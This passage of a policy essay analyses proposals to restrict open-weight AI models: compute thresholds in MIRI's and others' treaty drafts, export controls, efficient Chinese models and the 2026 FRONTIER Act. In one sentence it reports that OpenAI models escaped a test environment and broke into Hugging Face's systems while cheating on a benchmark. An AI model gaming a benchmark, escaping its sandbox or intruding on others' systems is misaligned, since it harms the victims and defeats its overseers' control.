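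Scher and colleagues mostly avoid the question of release by proposing to ban the training of new models with more than 10^24 FLOP, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Training runs of 10^22 FLOP or more would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Under the draft's fairly optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

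The draft is lenient about models that are already public. It counts between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025 and says that preventing people from using the open ones isn't feasible, so it caps further training of older models at 10^23 FLOP. The three-hour fine-tuning run uses about 1/24,000 of that compute and is far too small to need an inspector's approval. The agreement would therefore stop people from building a much stronger model on top of an old one, but not from removing the old model's safeguards. MIRI can accept this because its main fear is a future superintelligence, but someone worried mainly about bioweapons might find the gap unacceptable.

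The training article doesn't say whether a developer may publish a new model trained with, say, 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors can require changes before they approve a run, so they could perhaps insist that the weights stay private. The draft also bars countries from sharing prohibited research, including by publishing it. This could cover methods that greatly reduce the computation needed for training, ways of spreading training over many small sites, and designs for better AI chips. Developers often publish a technical paper with an open model, and under these rules the paper could be illegal even if the weights were not.

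### Publication as an export

The Future of Life Institute wanted to use national law to restrict some open-weight releases. Its *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) supported the ENFORCE Act, a bill then before Congress that would have let the Commerce Department control exports of certain AI systems. The paper also asked for an amendment that would count open-weight systems as exports if they met specified conditions. Without the amendment, a company that could not get a licence to send its weights to a Chinese laboratory might post them online, where the laboratory could download them.

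Publishing a model on the open internet sends it to every country at once, so the company would need permission for the most sensitive destination before it could publish at all. For models that meet the conditions, the amendment could therefore act as a ban on open release inside the United States too, unless the government was willing to license exports to its rivals.

The institute paired this with controls built into chips. Companies training advanced systems would have to use chips whose location can be verified and that can be switched off in an emergency. The institute argued that such chips would help against smuggling and might let America sell more chips to low-risk customers in China, since broad restrictions could be pushing the country towards self-reliance. It was therefore more willing to relax controls on hardware than on weights.

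In the same document, the Future of Life Institute asked for audits of open-weight systems before release. Unlike PauseAI's text, its proposal would require auditors to assume that users will remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model, and would let them suspend the release. A model would need an audit and a licence if it exceeded any one of several rough thresholds, such as 10^25 FLOP, 100 billion parameters or 2 trillion training tokens. The institute said that its compute threshold covered fewer than ten systems at the time. The token threshold would have covered many more. Meta had trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so that model would have needed a licence even though it used less training compute than Llama 2 70B. The Center for AI Policy had dropped its own token threshold the year before because of a similar problem.

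### Cheating, surveillance and cheaper training

All of these plans depend on finding the chips. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and that intelligence agencies can probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, which is enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100. A hidden cluster of 100 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in under ten months.

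They reply that, besides using satellites and power bills, governments could check sales records, interview technicians, protect whistleblowers, demand inspections at 24 hours' notice and require owners to report their chips. New chips are easier to track because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced ones. The low threshold also leaves some room for error. In 2025, a cheater who slightly exceeded 10^24 FLOP would probably have got a model no better than those already free to download, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Some cheating would still go undetected under the draft, but a small hidden cluster wouldn't immediately produce a superintelligence.

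The same measures alarm people who worry about state power. MIRI's draft would place inspectors in data centres, interview AI researchers and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse this. They argue that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling a superintelligence, and they point to precedents such as the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. They also suggest safeguards such as narrow powers and transparency. How convincing their argument is depends on whether the reader expects superintelligence soon. A reader who doesn't would be accepting real surveillance to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. The 16-chip limit would not affect nearly all hobbyists, since they rarely own half a million dollars' worth of hardware.

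Countries that refuse to sign are a problem for any treaty, and open weights make the problem worse because one holdout could publish a model for the whole world. PauseAI wants individual countries to act now, but says they can't be expected to pause for long while their competitors continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. Their plan would deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement, then turn to sanctions and, if necessary, to disrupting those countries' AI projects by other means. These measures have to stop a holdout before it publishes its model. If one did publish a model above the threshold, Miotti's treaty would at least make it illegal for people in member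 countries to keep it, though enforcing that would mean searching private computers.

The most serious difficulty is probably that reaching a given level of capability takes less computation each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed drops by a factor of three annually, slightly faster than Larsen's figure. After four years at that rate, a result that now takes 1,000 H100s for a month would take about 12, fewer than the draft lets people own without monitoring. Miotti proposes a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower them whenever a model matches the previous best with less computation. They also admit that new methods of distributed training are weakening one of their own proposals, the limits on connections between chips.

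Lower thresholds eventually cover ordinary computers, though. The MIRI researchers doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try. Their draft therefore restricts research. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep a compute threshold meaningful for decades. They compare the plan to American law on nuclear secrets, under which certain information is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even in a private company. They note that the courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

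## Efficient open models and the dispute of 2026 over release limits

By the end of 2024, developers could match Meta's best open model with far less compute than Meta had used. Llama 3.1 405B, published that July, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. In December the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3, which scored 88.5% on MMLU in DeepSeek's own tests, compared with 88.6% for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of what Meta had used. A regulator who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters in this calculation would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP and conclude that DeepSeek had used more compute than Meta.

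### Strong models below the thresholds

The developers' published figures for two later Chinese models give similar results.

| Open model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | above | above | below |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | above | below | below |
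| Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | above | below | below |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | above | below | below |

The MIRI and Miotti treaties, which set their thresholds at 10^24, would cover all four. PauseAI's threshold of 10^25 would cover only the oldest, and the 10^26 threshold common in American bills would cover none. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, the successor to its Kimi K2, in July 2026. K3 would exceed 10^26 only if the company had used more than 33 times as much compute on it as on K2.

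Equal MMLU scores don't prove equal ability, since good models were by then scoring close to the maximum. Part of DeepSeek's saving also came from its sparse design, which Meta could have chosen too. But the source of a saving makes no difference to whether a model falls below a compute threshold. At Larsen's rate of a factor of 2.5 a year, five months of progress should have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.5, but DeepSeek needed less than a tenth of Meta's compute. A regulator lowering the threshold on a steady schedule would have been far too slow.

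Training after the initial run causes a separate problem for compute thresholds. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which it made from DeepSeek-V3 mainly by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers until it learned to reason at length. This took about 147,000 chip-hours, against 2.8 million for DeepSeek-V3. R1 scored 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, up from DeepSeek-V3's 39%. Counting the extra training towards the threshold hardly helps, because it adds only about 5% to the total. R1 also uses much more computation to answer a question, and training thresholds don't include that computation.

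Distillation lets a developer benefit from computation that another developer has already done. DeepSeek used R1 to generate most of a set of 800,000 worked examples and trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on them. The resulting model scored 73% on the same competition. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the Alibaba model, it scored 47%. Even on generous assumptions about the length of the examples, the distillation took less than a thousandth of the compute that Alibaba had used to train the original model.

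### Lowering the line or testing the model

Supporters of thresholds reply that governments can lower them. This is a reasonable answer for closed models, because a regulator who notices that 3 × 10^24 FLOP can now achieve what once required 4 × 10^25 can extend the rules to models already in service. With open weights, the regulator usually learns about the improvement from a model that is already on thousands of hard drives.

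The other reply is to add a capability test. This suits release limits better than training limits, because a developer can test a finished model before uploading it. The Center for AI Policy's old "high risk" category, which started at 85% on MMLU, would have covered both DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Compute could still help decide which models to test. *Beyond the Binary* treats size as an imperfect but usable proxy for capability, and points out that some of the ten most downloaded open text models are about 400 times larger than others.

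Critics object to what happens when a model crosses the compute threshold. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) describes exemptions for low-compute models as a "regulatory cliff" because once an open model outgrows the exemption, its developer faces uncertain liability for what strangers do with it and has no clear way to comply. According to the essay, Alibaba's Qwen models alone have 160,000 published derivatives. The essay would still accept, if necessary, a duty on frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release and to document why they decided to publish. So at least some critics would accept tests before release if the developer makes the final decision.

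### Kimi K3 and the industry letter

Moonshot announced that Kimi K3 rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the release rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. The administration was divided. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, the White House adviser David Sacks publicly championed open weights while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought that parts of the administration leaned against open weights but had not asked for a full ban.

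On 24 July, a week after the Kimi announcement, 25 companies and organisations signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition, mainly because they argue that defenders against AI-assisted hacking need models as good as the attackers'. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want the law to deal separately with unlawful copying of closed models.

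An incident that month gave their argument about defence some support. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so it used open models on its own machines. This is a benefit of open models, but it's one case, and the closed models' owners could have fixed the problem by giving a trusted victim wider access.

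The signatories' request for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" is harder to defend, because a government that waits for a disaster can restrict only the next model. Many signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more people run their own models. Anthropic, which did not sign, has the opposite interest because it sells access to closed models.

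Anthropic published its own position on 27 July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called for action against industrial-scale distillation. Alexander found the statement ambiguous, because Anthropic supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" at a time when the industry expected open models to be capable of dangerous hacking within a year. AI Frontiers had reported the year before that Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied for licensing developers and for export controls on frontier models. This is consistent with Amodei's statement, since a licence is not a ban, but the RAAIA shows that the distinction can mean little to an open developer.

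### Did the safety groups want a ban?

Some defenders of open weights suspected that AI safety organisations were behind the talk of restrictions. Alexander answered that most of these organisations are neutral. He knew of none that treated the issue as central, though he asked readers to tell him if he had missed one.

He seems to be right about the groups' emphasis. PauseAI's treaty proposal never mentions open weights, the group's February march was about a pause, and MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing open models. "Collateral damage" also fits the treaty text by Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI. The text doesn't single out open models, but it would make all four in the table above illegal to keep.

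The account is less accurate about earlier years, when Larsen, Elmore and the Future of Life Institute all made demands aimed specifically at open weights. Even at MIRI, researchers studied release limits separately. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) analysed them as an administrative prior restraint and thought that the First Amendment probably protects model algorithms but not weights.

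Alexander's reasons for neutrality won't reassure many users of open models. He doubts that open weights can last. He expects criminals to use them for hacking, the public to panic and the government to ban them, so he thinks safety advocates needn't use political capital on a ban now. He thinks society has time to wait because the best open models are about six months behind the closed ones, and because AI would make a bioterrorist twice as effective before making one a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come first. He admits that there may be no small attack in between, because bioterrorism is rare and AI improves quickly. The signatories of the industry letter would also leave open models alone until somebody gets hurt, but they hope to avoid the harm that Alexander is fairly sure will come.

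### What export controls can still reach

Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. It could do this because it ran the models itself, and the letter would have achieved almost nothing if Anthropic had already published the weights.

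Khawam concludes that export controls can still work on open-weight risks, "but only at the right chokepoints". One plausible chokepoint is the period before publication, when a single company holds the weights. But American export rules generally don't apply to published information. The Biden administration followed that principle in its January 2025 rule on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The rule covered closed weights and exempted open ones, so a developer could avoid it by publishing. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The Future of Life Institute's amendment to the ENFORCE Act was meant to close the gap in export controls for published weights.

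Governments can also restrict chips, which a Chinese laboratory needs for its next model even if its last one is out of their reach. These limits have had mixed results so far. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the American export limits of 2022.

Export controls cannot stop an American from downloading Kimi K3, because they apply to what leaves the country, not what enters it. A ban on Chinese models would need another legal power, perhaps the one the Commerce Department used in 2024 to prohibit sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Such a ban could work against cloud companies and websites that host the models, but hardly against someone with a copy at home.

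### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July, the day before the industry letter. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. (The printed text has "10✖26", which taken literally is 260.)

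The bill allows developers to release a model's weights without a permit, but they must publish a report with their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results before or at the same time as the upload. This requirement applies to open weights because the bill's definition of "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy. A company that first sells access to a model and later releases the weights would normally have to publish a second report, because the bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification".

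Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also write a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor. The framework has to cover the security of "nonpublic model weights", a wording that avoids the conflict with open models in the 2023 licensing ideas. If a company exceeds $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, a licensed independent organisation must assess it at least every six months. The organisation judges whether the benefits of the company's models outweigh their catastrophic risks, but the text gives it no veto over a release.

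Only the Secretary of Commerce can stop a release, by issuing an emergency order against a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed with a new finding each time, so the Secretary could keep a model's weights private indefinitely. Otherwise the developer may publish unless the government finds a reason to intervene, which is far better for open models than the RAAIA's requirement that the developer of a high-concern model persuade the agency before publishing.

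It also gives the government little time. A developer can publish the risk report and the weights at the same time, and the order would then come too late. The largest companies are unlikely to surprise anyone, since outside assessors would already have access to their records. But at the prices used earlier for the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill, 10^26 FLOP costs about $200 million, so a well-funded start-up could train a covered model and stay below the $1 billion threshold. It would have to do little more than publish the report and give notice of any serious incidents.

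An order also applies to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. It binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it doesn't bind a stranger who has downloaded a copy. But because the bill adds the computation used for fine-tuning to that used for the original model, a hobbyist who publishes an altered version of a covered open model could count as a frontier developer and have to file a report, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on which modifications are substantial, and could presumably use them to exempt hobbyists.

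Under the bill, regulators may raise the compute threshold but never lower it. They must consider gains in algorithmic efficiency when they review it, even though such gains are a reason to lower it. If open developers keep matching older models with a tenth of the compute, an open model trained with 10^25 FLOP could equal today's covered models and have no obligations under the bill. The safety groups' proposals of 2023 to 2025 relied on lowering thresholds for this reason. However, the rule gives hobbyists and small developers valuable protection against a threshold that gradually falls until it covers them.

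Safety advocates have welcomed the bill, with reservations. Fathom (2026), a group that promotes independent verification of AI, called it the most complete federal framework of its kind. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

### The other federal drafts

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and the court would weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court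 to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. His objection is especially strong for open weights, because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken block, is permanent. Open models would therefore be harder to stop under Anthropic's draft than under the FRONTIER Act.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill with a stronger power to block releases. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let them challenge a blocked release in court. The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September. The effect on open developers would depend largely on whether the requirement covers what a model can do after someone removes its safeguards.

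The SAFE AI Act is also still an outline. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 19 November 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement doesn't mention open weights, and the sponsors were still asking safety experts for advice on the text. Like the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, this one would presumably work only before a model is released.

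The two House proposals differ more clearly on state law. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, and its wording appears to also bar them from requiring state approval before a release. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", so a state might still be able to require a permit before a company publishes weights. One strict state could then affect open releases across the country, since developers have no practical way to keep published weights out of a single state such as California.
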